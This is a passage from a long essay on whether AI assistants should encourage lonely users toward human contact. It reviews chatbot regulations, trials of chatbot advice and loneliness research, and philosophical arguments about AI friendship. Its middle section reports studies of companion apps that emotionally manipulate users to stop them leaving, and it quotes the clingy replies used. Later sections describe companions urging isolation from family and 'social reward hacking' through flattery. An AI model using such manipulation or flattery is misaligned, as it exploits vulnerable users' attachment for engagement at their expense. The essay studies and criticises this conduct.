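|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | If the chatbot could mislead a reasonable person; every three hours for known minors | Every three hours for known minors | Not required |
| New York | At the start and every three hours | Not required | Not required |
| China, December 2025 draft | Required | After two hours of continuous use | Not required, but replacing social contact may not be a design goal |

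None of these rules requires a chatbot to suggest that a lonely user call a friend. That may be partly because a regulator can easily check whether a notice appeared on time, but would struggle to decide whether a chatbot should have mentioned a user's family.

The timers would also miss most of the use that researchers have studied. In the trial with 981 people, the conversations that shifted preferences towards AI took 140 minutes in total over 28 days, less than one three-hour interval. The woman's half-hour at one in the morning would not set off a timer either.

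### Shi and colleagues' proposals

Shi and colleagues think SB 243 is a good start but covers too few products and too short a period. They find its definition of a companion chatbot reasonably broad, but want the law to state clearly that it includes assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A law for companion apps alone would miss most of the emotional support that people start getting from chatbots without seeking it.

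They also argue that the main risk is a gradual change in whom people turn to, which no single conversation would reveal. They propose several measures to deal with this:

- When people sign up, companies would warn them that use may come to involve emotional support, that it could reduce their preference for human connection, and that AI is no substitute for it.
- During a conversation, the system would notify users when it detects a shift from a task to emotional support.
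- From time to time, it would encourage them to share the same concern with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional.
- Regulators would cap how much a chatbot can remember from one emotionally supportive conversation to the next.
- Companies would stop using emotional conversations to increase engagement, such as time spent or return visits.
- Major platforms would publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes with loneliness or less human contact.

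Only the periodic prompts are steering in the most direct sense. Unlike a timed break, they concern the worry the user has just described. The warning at sign-up is much milder, but people may click through it as they do with terms of service, months before they first mention a quarrel.

Notices that a conversation has turned emotional should be correct more often than notices that a user has become attached, because emotional conversations are more common. If 3% of conversations are emotional and the detector is as accurate as the one imagined earlier, about 74% of the notices would be correct, compared with 12% for attachment. But even a correct notice could be unwelcome. If the woman has just admitted she is frightened of losing her oldest friend, being told that the conversation has become emotional could make her feel she has done something wrong.

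Training a model to give the prompts on schedule would conflict with Anthropic's argument against fixed rules. A company could avoid this by having the app display the prompts instead, although they would probably fit the conversation less well.

Shi and colleagues want to limit chatbots' memory because it makes a chatbot feel familiar and speeds up attachment. The limit would also stop a chatbot from following up on a user's quarrel with a friend. A narrower rule could let the chatbot remember the people in a user's life but forget most of what she confided, though users might find it odd if it remembered the friend's name and not the quarrel.

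A company could remove engagement from its targets without interrupting anyone's conversation. Companies that reward longer conversations have a reason to make their models flatter users and avoid suggestions that might end a conversation. Without that incentive, they would lose less by steering users toward other people, but they could still earn money from users who keep subscribing because they are attached to the chatbot.

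The proposed audits would look for correlations, so they would have the same weakness as the surveys of heavy users. A company could learn more by showing the prompts to a random half of its users and asking all of them some months later how often they had seen their friends.

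## Whether steering works

No published experiment has directly tested whether a chatbot can increase people's contact with others by suggesting it. The indirect evidence is moderately encouraging. People often say they act on a chatbot's advice, and a single sentence from a chatbot can change what they do next. But most of this evidence concerns other kinds of advice, or sentences that keep people in the chat.

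### What would count as success

Steering works if users have more or better contact with other people than they would if the same assistant didn't steer them. If the assistant suggests that a user ring a friend who has gone silent, she might agree but never ring, or she might close the app and watch videos until three in the morning. A company that measured success by agreeable answers or shorter sessions would count both as successes, even though the friends still weren't speaking.

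Even a call doesn't prove that the suggestion worked, since she might have rung anyway, and the call could end in another quarrel. With invented numbers, the benefit from 100 conversations like hers might be:

good contacts gained = 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8

Here the assistant makes a suggestion in half of the conversations, and 40% of those users then get in touch. Half of those who do would not have done so otherwise, and 80% of the contacts go well.

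A fall in loneliness isn't enough to show that steering works either. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) argues that loneliness scores can miss harm, because someone who sees fewer people may become worse at connecting with them before she feels lonely. A test of steering therefore has to measure how much contact users have with other people and how well it goes.

### The missing experiment

*General-Purpose LLM Chatbots as Informal Step-0 Support* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, preprint, December 2025) reviewed studies of how chatbots affect people's connections with one another. "Step 0" is the help people try before they reach any formal service. From 5,302 records, the researchers found eight studies they could pool. None of the eight measured whether people sought help from others, intended to, or moved from the chatbot to human support.

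The pooled results are weaker than they look. In the four experiments, with only 174 participants in total, talking to AI improved social connectedness by 1.29 standard deviations, enough to put the average person above about 90% of the comparison group. That is a far larger benefit than any of the bigger trials found. The estimate depended heavily on individual studies, and Wei and colleagues think it applies to structured, purpose-built programmes, not everyday use. The four surveys, with 3,325 participants, showed no clear association between chatbot use and connectedness.

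Their search ended in June 2025. Since then, researchers have randomly assigned people to confide in chatbots, to stop using them, and to use versions that flatter or challenge the user. As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have compared an assistant that encourages human contact with the same assistant without that encouragement.

Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, asked 89 people to use AI for social and emotional conversations over five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. Perceived attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group. But getting people to open an app they already have is much easier than getting them to phone someone who may not answer, so the study is a poor guide to whether an assistant could persuade users to make that call.

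### Acting on a chatbot's advice

The best evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the British government's AI Security Institute. In the study, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

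The gap of 16 percentage points doesn't measure how much the advice changed people's behaviour, because the control group also received advice, but on other topics. Someone the chatbot told to sleep more and someone it told to try watercolours could both say they had followed its advice, and either might have done the same without it. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how many people with similar problems went to bed earlier without receiving any advice. The participants also reported on their own behaviour, and some may have said they followed the advice in order to seem cooperative.

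Even so, people seem to take such advice seriously. About 70% of those who discussed relationships said they had followed it. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems, but 62% of those who called their problem very severe still said they had followed it. The woman's quarrel is upsetting but not desperate, so it may be the kind of problem where people are most likely to follow advice.

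Luettgau and colleagues also varied the chatbot's instructions. Telling it to give more actionable advice did not reliably change whether people followed the advice. Giving it personal information, such as the user's answers to questions about the problem, raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The gain was small, but the chatbot knew far less about these people than an assistant knows after months of conversations.

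The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse right afterwards than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference. Those who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

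This result is weaker evidence against steering than it seems. The well-being score combined measures of mood, depression, anxiety, job satisfaction and more, across people with very different problems, so a few repaired friendships would hardly have changed it. And because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped.

### An app that recommends other people

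Flourish is a well-being app whose chatbot, Sunnie, talks to users about their mood and recommends something to do. Its makers want it to encourage connections with other people and not only with AI, so a trial of the app is the closest there is to a test of steering. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates either to use Flourish at least twice a week for six weeks or to go without it.

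| Outcome | With the app: start → week 6 | Without the app: start → week 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (3 to 9) | 5.58 → 5.10 | 5.60 → 5.40 |
| Belonging on campus (0 to 10) | 5.64 → 6.11 | 5.61 → 5.68 |
| Closeness to the university (1 to 7) | 3.25 → 3.52 | 3.24 → 3.31 |

At the end, the students with the app scored an average of 0.30 points lower on loneliness than the others. That is about 0.18 SD, equivalent to three in ten of them moving one answer from "often" to "some of the time". In a model that used every survey, the changes in loneliness and belonging were statistically significant, and the change in closeness narrowly missed significance. The final gap in loneliness is weaker evidence on its own. If the groups were about equal in size, its margin of error is roughly 0.35 points either way, so the true gap could be zero.

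Sunnie sometimes directed students to other people, encouraging them to share good news, compliment someone, have a meaningful conversation or work through a conflict. It also recommended journaling, breathing exercises and walks in nature. The trial didn't measure how often students met anyone, and it can't separate the effects of the social activities from those of the rest of the app.

Cachia and colleagues suspect that students became less lonely partly because they took real-world steps such as expressing gratitude. When the researchers asked students about using the app, 22% credited the chatbot with helping them and only 8% credited the activities. Students volunteered these comments, so they are a rough guide to what helped, but they don't particularly support the idea that steering made students less lonely. The app also awards badges and streaks for chats and journal entries, so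 a student could keep a long streak without speaking to anybody.

Students in the comparison group received nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from having something new to do, or from expecting it to help. In the Canadian trial, the chatbot Sam reduced loneliness no more than a daily journal entry did. Two of the Flourish researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third, Julian De Freitas, advises it and owns shares. The researchers who recruited the students and collected the data declared no such interest.

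A device can also make human contact easier without recommending it. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone received an Amazon Echo, a voice assistant. One man used his to video-call his niece. Loneliness fell slightly over three months, and fell more among those whose Echo had a screen for video. That difference could be chance in such a small group, but it fits the idea that the calls helped more than the conversations with the machine.

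### Whether reminders can backfire

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that legally required reminders that a chatbot isn't human may do nothing, or may harm the people they are meant to protect (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*).

They point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know they aren't talking to a person, and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Since confiding tends to make people feel closer, a reminder that the chatbot isn't human might even strengthen the attachment. And being told that their one source of support isn't a person could make someone who already feels alone feel lonelier. Campos-Castillo fears that, in the most extreme case, a user might want to leave this reality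 to join the chatbot.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo have evidence for their first point, and if users already know that a chatbot isn't human, telling them again gives them no new information. The rest of their argument is mostly inference. People confide in chatbots because chatbots aren't human, but that doesn't show that a notice every three hours makes them confide more. The researchers also mention a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join a chatbot, but this doesn't show that a reminder contributed. They don't claim to have settled the matter. Michigan State University (2026) describes their paper as a commentary that urges researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

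An earlier experiment by Mourey, Olson and Yoon gives some support to reminders. Lifelike products did less to reduce people's expected need for human contact when the researchers pointed out that the products weren't alive. But the participants had spent only a few minutes with a household product, so they had little chance to become attached to it. A reminder might help a casual user and still hurt someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

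A suggestion to spend time with someone could backfire in a similar way. Telling a lonely man to call a friend may only remind him that he has nobody to call. An assistant can lower this risk by first asking about the people in his life, whereas a timed reminder is the same for everyone.

### What helps people who are lonely

Researchers were testing ways to reduce loneliness long before chatbots. Masi, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness*, sorted programmes by whether they taught social skills, offered support, created opportunities to meet people, or tried to change how lonely people think about others. Across 20 randomised comparisons, loneliness fell by about 0.2 SD on average. Programmes that tried to change people's thinking reduced it by about 0.6 SD, while those that created opportunities to meet people made almost no difference.

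This fits the finding that lonely people are quick to notice signs of rejection. If a man takes a colleague's short reply as proof that his colleagues dislike him, inviting him to more lunches gives him more short replies to worry about. He may gain more from learning to consider that the colleague was busy.

The 0.6 SD estimate came from only four studies, so it could easily be too high. *The effectiveness of psychological interventions for loneliness* (Hickin and colleagues, 2021), a later review of mostly randomised trials, found an average reduction in loneliness of about 0.4 SD. These programmes typically involved several sessions in which people practised questioning their own assumptions, which is much more than a remark at the end of a chat.

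More social contact can reduce loneliness in people who lack it. The Canadian students who texted a fellow student every day became less lonely, although nobody tried to change how they thought. They had just arrived at university, and many knew hardly anyone. Someone who has felt lonely for ten years among the same friends probably needs a different kind of help.

People also misjudge how others will respond to them. In *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude*, Epley and Schroeder (2014) asked some Chicago commuters to talk to a stranger on the way to work and others to sit alone. Those who talked had a more pleasant journey, although other commuters predicted the opposite.

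In *The Surprise of Reaching Out* (2022), Liu, Rim and colleagues studied people who already knew each other. In some experiments, students wrote a short note to a friend they hadn't been in touch with for a while and guessed how much the friend would appreciate it. The friends appreciated the notes more than the senders expected. The researchers found that recipients gave more weight to the pleasant surprise of hearing from someone than senders realised.

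Telling people that an old friend would be glad to hear from them may not be enough to get them to reach out. Aknin and Sandstrom (2024), in *People are surprisingly hesitant to reach out to old friends*, gave people time to write to an old friend and send the message. Fewer than a third did, even though they wanted to, had the friend's contact details and thought the friend would be glad to hear from them. In a later experiment, some people first spent a few minutes messaging friends they were still in touch with. This practice increased the number who then wrote to an old friend by two-thirds.

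None of this research fits the woman's situation exactly. Liu's students had drifted apart from their friends without a quarrel, and their friends weren't reading their messages without answering. The woman could be right that a call would be unwelcome this week. An assistant that assured her the friend would welcome it would be guessing, and if it was wrong, she might not trust the assistant or the friend next time.

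### What a useful suggestion would contain

These findings favour suggestions that are specific and easy to carry out. If the woman has mentioned that she and her friend used to walk together on Sundays, the assistant could say, "You could ask if she wants to walk this Sunday. People are often happier to hear from a friend than we expect. Shall we write the message?"

The suggestion names one person and one small thing to do. It also draws on what the woman has said, and people in Luettgau's trial were slightly more likely to follow advice that drew on what they had said. It addresses her fear of a cold reply without promising that her friend will be warm. Offering to write the message together gives her a chance to practise, which helped Aknin and Sandstrom's participants more than good intentions did. If she thinks the friend's silence means the friendship is over, the assistant could also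 ask what else the silence might mean.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a paper on how relationships with AI could end safely, draws on psychological theory about what people need from relationships and reaches similar conclusions. It recommends that companion apps remind users of their past social successes, encourage them to reconnect with people they know, and offer concrete ways to do it. Users have not yet tried the proposed features.

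Someone with no close friends needs a different suggestion. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the Canadian trial, advises people who feel cut off to reach out to "your classmate, a neighbour, the barista", according to UBC. For a shy person, that would be much easier than confessing something to a friend. The assistant should also be ready to drop the suggestion, for example if the user is afraid of the person.

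### How companion apps delay a goodbye

When users try to end a conversation, some companion apps try to keep them talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps responded to a goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. Some replies made users feel they were leaving too soon, and others implied that leaving would hurt the companion or hinted at something they would miss. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, were manipulative. De Freitas owns shares in the company, so that comparison would be more convincing if someone else repeated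 it, although two people coded the replies and agreed on every one from Flourish.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave each person one of six replies at random, and they were then free to leave.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Further messages they sent |
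|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The promise of one more thing kept people in the conversation about six times as long as the polite farewell did. They stayed out of curiosity, not enjoyment. The clingier replies often annoyed people, who stayed to object or to excuse themselves politely. In three-quarters of the conversations that continued, the person said again that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on deep attachment.

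A company might not learn from complaints that anything was wrong. When another 1,137 people read these replies, the one that described grabbing the user's arm made them much more inclined to stop using the app (74 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye). The curiosity hook did not, although people recognised it as manipulative.

In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said their AI companions claimed to need them and urged them to put the relationship first. When one woman's parents didn't want her to go to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious that sort of emotional fulfilment was to her. These users were recalling what their companions had said, so the interviews can't show how common such messages are.

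The goodbye experiment is strong evidence that wording changes behaviour, because the researchers assigned the replies at random and measured what people did. But ringing a friend takes more effort and courage than typing one more message to a chatbot that is already open, and it usually happens hours later, when the user may no longer be thinking about what the assistant said. So an assistant that can hold someone's attention for another 82 seconds may not be able to get them to make a call.

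The end of a conversation might still be a good time to steer. Wishing the woman luck with tomorrow's call would remind her of her plan as she leaves, without prolonging the conversation.

### A trial that could settle the question

A trial of steering should recruit adults who have recently discussed personal matters with a general-purpose assistant, exclude people in crisis, and randomly assign participants to one of four groups for 12 weeks.

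| Group | What the assistant does | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | Comforts and helps, and discusses contacting people only if the user raises it | Shows what happens without steering |
| Human contact | Also suggests contacting a particular person when this fits, and offers to help | Tests steering |
| Other suggestions | Suggests something else as often, such as a walk or an early night | Shows whether any good suggestion would do as much |
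| No assistant | Software blocks AI assistants | Shows whether steering makes up for contact that AI displaces |

The main comparison would be between the first two groups, and the researchers should say so in advance. They could tell participants that the study compares versions of an assistant without saying how the versions differ, which would make it harder for people to report what the researchers hoped to hear. Zhao and colleagues had a similar aim when they asked their comparison group to give up AI for a day. People in the fourth group would know they had lost their assistant, so the researchers should treat their reports with more caution.

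As its main outcome, the trial could measure how often people met friends or relatives from outside their household in the past seven days, using a question from the plan by Fréget and colleagues. Asking it in each of the last four weeks and averaging the answers would reduce the influence of one unusually busy week. The researchers should also record calls, dinners eaten alone and scores on the three-item loneliness scale, and ask how the most recent contact went. With permission, they could ask a friend of each participant the same questions. The friend could confirm the meetings and might also say that some of the calls were unwelcome.

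A twelve-week trial would allow time for several suggestions and for friendships to change. Another survey three months after the trial would show whether people kept up the contact once the assistant stopped suggesting it.

A difference of 0.1 SD is a sensible target, since it is about as large as the fall in loneliness when people gave up AI for two weeks. If the number of weekly meetings had a standard deviation of 2, it would mean one extra meeting every five weeks. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the standard formula gives:

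people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

A trial with four groups would need about 6,280 people to finish it. If a fifth dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 7,850, which is fewer than took part in the French trial. They would need fewer if they adjusted for how often people met others before the trial. If the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.6, about 1,000 people per group would be enough.

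Recruiting the right people matters more than any such adjustment. Suppose the researchers enrolled all kinds of users and only a quarter ever had a conversation in which a suggestion made sense. An effect of 0.1 SD in that quarter would average 0.025 SD across the whole group, and detecting it would take about 25,000 people per group.

The trial should also compare people who start with few close ties and people who start with many, because an assistant might help the first and discourage the second. If there are equal numbers of each, detecting a 0.1 SD difference between the effects on them would take about 6,300 people per trial group, four times as many as the main comparison. Only a large company, or several working with outside researchers, could easily run a trial of that size.

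Even the smaller trial, with 1,570 people in each group, would have a margin of error of about ±0.07 SD. An estimate of zero would therefore rule out all but a very small average benefit from the suggestions tested.

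## The argument for steering, premise by premise

The case for steering rests on four premises:

1. Relationships with other people matter to well-being in ways that chatbots do not match.
2. Chatbot use reduces those relationships for some users.
3. Steering can restore them at an acceptable cost.
4. An assistant may properly try.

If all four premises are true, an assistant should sometimes encourage human contact. Researchers can test the first three, at least in part. The fourth is a moral claim, and someone could reject it even if steering worked perfectly.

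### Human ties and health

The best-known evidence that human ties matter is about survival. *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010) pooled 148 studies that followed 308,849 people for an average of seven and a half years. People with stronger social relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving. About 29% of the participants died, so if half had strong ties and half had weak ones, roughly 25 of every 100 people with strong ties would have died, compared with 33 of every 100 with weak ties.

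The link was strongest for measures that combined several kinds of involvement, such as marriage, a large network and group membership (91% higher odds), and weakest for not living alone (19%, not quite statistically significant). *Public health nurses for case finding, assessment and referral* describes a later analysis of 70 studies with 3.4 million participants, in which isolation raised the risk of dying by 29% and loneliness raised it by 26%. The World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection links loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year, according to WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025).

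Isolation may not cause all of these deaths. Illness can keep people at home, and poverty can both isolate people and shorten their lives. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues found that the link did not depend on how healthy people were at the start, which suggests that illness isn't the whole explanation. But they point out that nobody can randomly assign people to be isolated.

Two recent studies used genetics to investigate cause and effect. People inherit genetic variants more or less at random, so if variants that make loneliness slightly more likely also go with depression, loneliness probably contributes to depression. This method, called Mendelian randomisation, fails if the variants affect depression in some other way. One of the studies, *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health* (Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues, 2026), combined it with ordinary comparisons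 and comparisons between siblings, mostly using UK Biobank, a study of about half a million British adults. All three methods suggested that loneliness harms mental health and that isolation makes people less happy. Depression also made people lonelier. The researchers found no consistent evidence that loneliness or isolation causes heart disease, stroke or diabetes, though they couldn't rule it out.

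*Social isolation and 59 common health conditions* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 489,741 people from the same database. Isolated people had a 28% higher risk of dying over about 12 years, but isolation was not associated with most of the 59 conditions. For the diseases it was associated with, the genetic analysis gave little evidence that isolation was the cause.

The evidence that human ties protect mood is therefore stronger than the evidence that they protect the heart. An assistant shouldn't tell the woman with the silent friend that losing touch is as dangerous as smoking.

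None of these studies compared people with chatbots. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues excluded studies in which the only support came from something nonhuman, such as a pet. One of the genetic results could also support the case for chatbots. When Hilliard and colleagues took loneliness into account, the apparent effect of isolation on happiness disappeared. If isolation makes people unhappy only by making them lonely, a chatbot that cured loneliness might do as much good as a friend.

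So far, chatbots relieve loneliness for an hour much more reliably than for a month. But a better chatbot might provide lasting relief, and then the health evidence would no longer show that people need one another. The first premise would have to rest on the value of friendship apart from its effects on health.

### Whether an AI can be a friend

Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, argue that a friendship requires only that the interactions be mostly rewarding and that both sides have good intentions. They think an AI can have good intentions without feelings, because its makers can give it the user's well-being as a goal. They compare such an AI to a stoic friend, who may help a grieving person more than a friend overcome with sympathy. They conclude that there is "no moral responsibility to discourage" friendships with AI, and that companies may even have a duty to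 protect these friendships.

Their account also excludes some chatbots. They write that a con artist who befriends someone to exploit them isn't a friend, even if he feels bad about it. By the same test, a companion chatbot whose makers trained it to prolong conversations, whether or not this is good for the user, would not be a friend either.

Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that a user can't be a friend to a chatbot, because the chatbot has no good of its own for the user to care about. Critics usually make the opposite complaint, that the chatbot can't care about the user. Lott and Hasselberger imagine a program called Lamentbot, which plays a miserable character so that therapists can practise. A virus that made the character cheerful would break the program without making anyone happier.

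On this view, someone with an AI companion can receive comfort but doesn't get the pleasure of helping a friend and seeing them do well. They also get less practice at patience and forgiveness, which the woman will need if she wants to mend the quarrel. The argument applies to current AI systems but would fail for a future system that had interests of its own.

Helton (2026) goes further in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, arguing that trying to be friends with a chatbot is bad for a person in itself because the attempt must fail, much as someone who practises pseudo-science fails to gain knowledge. She accepts that the relationship may still be worth having overall, for example if it relieves painful loneliness. A reader named Luke commented on her essay that there is nothing wrong with tying your own legs together if you want to, even though it stops you walking.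 This objection seems right for people who know what a chatbot is and want only comfort, but it is weaker for people who are hoping for a friend.

Other philosophers disagree about whether feeling loved is enough. Open Forum's *Artificially yours…* reviews a 2026 book by Valerie Tiberius, who distinguishes "between being loved and feeling loved". The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* reports that Danaher, who defends friendship with robots, argues that we can judge even our human friends only by how they behave. But behaviour is only evidence of what someone intends, and it can mislead. For example, a man whose wife has pretended for years to love him may feel loved every day even though he isn't.

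The case for steering requires only that people provide something valuable that chatbots don't, so it doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Many users of companion chatbots already think people provide this. For *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. Nearly all the Replika users said they would prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed. One man, who described himself as married to his Replika, took it for walks in the park on his phone, but said this wasn't the same as holding hands with a person.

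*Tool or Companion?* (Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) adds that a chatbot isn't accountable for what it says. A friend who tells the woman to cut someone off may have to explain herself at the next birthday party.

Munn and Weijers value friendships with AI to the extent that these "do not replace or deter more valuable relationships". So even if they are right about friendship, it still matters whether chatbots displace human relationships.

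### Why this alarm might not fade

The best support for the second premise is that people had slightly less human contact when they used AI more, in both experiments that tested this. The obvious objection is that researchers have raised this alarm before, and the harms that HomeNet found among new Internet users had mostly disappeared within three years. Munn and Weijers compare the worry about AI friends to early objections to online friendship, and they reject that worry again in *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good* (2025).

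HomeNet's researchers thought the harms faded because people's friends and families came online. This can't help in the same way with a chatbot, because however many of the woman's friends start using ChatGPT, she won't be talking to them when she talks to it.

This reply depends on the researchers' explanation, which they couldn't confirm. If HomeNet's families grew tired of chatting with strangers, people may grow tired of chatbots too. If the first results were partly due to chance, the same could be true of the early results on AI.

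Chatbots could also start to bring people together, as instant messaging did for the Internet. An assistant might, for example, find an evening when four friends are free and book a table. The harm would then fade because companies had built human contact into the product, which is close to what supporters of steering want. Every year or two, researchers could repeat the experiment in which people gave up AI, to see whether the gain in contact was shrinking.

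The premise also applies to only some users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on AI companions mixed and notes that their effects seem to depend on the user, the design and the pattern of use. Manoli and colleagues interviewed a divorced father who stopped looking for dates as soon as he met his Replika, because she gave him everything he needed "without the hassle". They also interviewed a woman who had withdrawn from the world because of a visible disability. She worked out a plan with her Replika for leaving the house, which included texting it if she needed help.

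The father may not have lost anything. He had already decided that romance was unrealistic while he was raising a child, so he may have given up only a search that would have failed. Or he may have stopped a few months before he would have met someone. We can't tell which from an interview, but his case shows why a drop in contact isn't always a loss that an assistant should try to reverse.

### What steering could cost

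The third premise has the least direct evidence, since nobody has published a trial comparing a chatbot that suggests seeing people with one that doesn't. The best support is indirect. People often say they act on a chatbot's advice, and a few minutes of practice can help them contact old friends.

A serious objection is that steering could hurt the people it is meant to help. About a third of the users Manoli and colleagues interviewed reported harmful consequences, including shame about their relationships with AI. One man kept his Replika secret from his family and friends because they "would think I am crazy". If the chatbot asked him whether he had considered talking to a friend, he might take the question as a sign that something was wrong with him. He could then stop confiding in the chatbot and still not confide in anyone else.

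More contact isn't always good for people. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues note that bad relationships are associated with a higher risk of death, and that the effects of marriage depend on how good the marriage is.

The reply is that steering can be very cheap. A user who doesn't need a suggestion can ignore it in a few seconds, while a locked app could cost someone the only conversation they would have had that night. In general, a prompt is worth giving if:

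chance it suits the user × benefit if it does > chance it doesn't × cost if it doesn't

A gentle question can pass this test even if most people who receive it don't need it. If a session limit harms people who don't need it as much as it helps those who do, it passes only if more than half of the people who receive it need it.

### Offers and pressure

Even if steering works, a company may have no right to do it. The objection is that steering is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people's choices for their own good. Adults are entitled to spend the evening with a chatbot if they want to, and few people would welcome an assistant that kept correcting how they live.

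But an offer doesn't interfere with anyone's choices, because it adds an option that the user can refuse without consequence. Pressure makes refusing unpleasant or penalizes it. An assistant that asks "Would you like help writing to her?" is making an offer, while one that says "We can talk again once you've called her" is applying pressure, even if the call would do the user good. Repeating an offer can also turn it into pressure. By the third time in one night, the woman might agree just to make the assistant stop.

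Some companion apps pressure users to stay away from other people. Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described companions that made their love conditional on how much the user put into the relationship. Some companions told users that their family or friends didn't deserve to see them vulnerable. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends that companions let conversations end naturally and never express jealousy or distress when someone leaves. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that companions should encourage time with friends and family and respond warmly when users mention other relationships.

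An assistant that made the woman feel guilty about neglecting her friend would be using the manipulative apps' methods for a better purpose. She would still have less control over her decision, and she might call her friend resentfully.

A user's attachment to an assistant makes it harder to keep an offer free of pressure. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people accept advice more readily from those they feel close to. The users with the most reason to receive a suggestion may therefore find it hardest to refuse. An assistant can reduce this problem by explaining its suggestion, asking only once and letting users switch the suggestions off.

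An AI companion that is warm at any hour and never mentions anyone else also influences how its user spends the evening, so never steering isn't neutral. That doesn't justify every kind of influence, but a company can't avoid responsibility by having its companion say nothing about a user's friends.

### Whose goals count

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Researchers have often treated those goals as fixed. Kirk and colleagues point out that a long relationship with an AI can change what a person wants, so the system may shape the goals it is supposed to serve. They use the term socioaffective alignment for aligning AI with human goals while accounting for this mutual influence.

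They describe three dilemmas. An AI can give people what they want now or challenge them for the sake of what they will want later. It can help people make decisions while changing the preferences behind them. And it can provide good company while making human company seem less necessary.

All three apply to the woman. Tonight she wants sympathy, but in a month she may wish she had called her friend. Asking her then wouldn't settle the matter, because a month of nightly sympathy from a chatbot could change her answer. Anthropic's test of reliance has the same problem.

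Kirk and colleagues suggest judging these relationships by whether they meet the basic psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (feeling connected to others). This helps because needs change less than wishes do, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between the needs. For example, respecting the woman's autonomy may mean letting her lose a friend. When an AI does try to change someone's behaviour, Kirk and colleagues favour information and sound arguments, if the user wants that kind of help.

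One partial solution is to ask people early. When the woman first used the assistant, before she had grown attached to it, it could have asked whether she would want it to speak up if she seemed to be withdrawing from other people. If she later changed her mind, the assistant could remind her of her earlier answer and then accept the new one. But many people would answer without thinking, and a later view can be wiser than an earlier one. For example, someone who expected to hate living alone may find that it suits them.

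### Companies that profit from conversation

Commercial incentives make this harder. Kirk and colleagues describe a risk they call social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social cues to shape what users want in ways that raise its short-term scores, such as conversation length or user ratings, at the expense of users' well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model will learn to flatter if flattery earns high ratings in training.

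Sometimes the appeal is deliberate. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises. They also cite a 2023 report that people spent four times as long with Character.AI as with ChatGPT.

These incentives strengthen the case for steering, because few companies will do it well without outside pressure. They are also a reason to distrust a company that steers its users. The company could make its suggestions too weak for anyone to act on and still advertise itself as responsible. Or it could send lonely users to a dating app that pays for referrals.

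The second problem is fairly simple to fix. An assistant could suggest only people the user has mentioned, or services that don't pay the company. Dealing with the first would require outsiders to measure whether users really see more of other people.

The best answer to the charge of paternalism is to make honest offers that users can turn off. This answer doesn't justify making users feel guilty or locking apps for adults who haven't asked for that.

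### Four rules and six users

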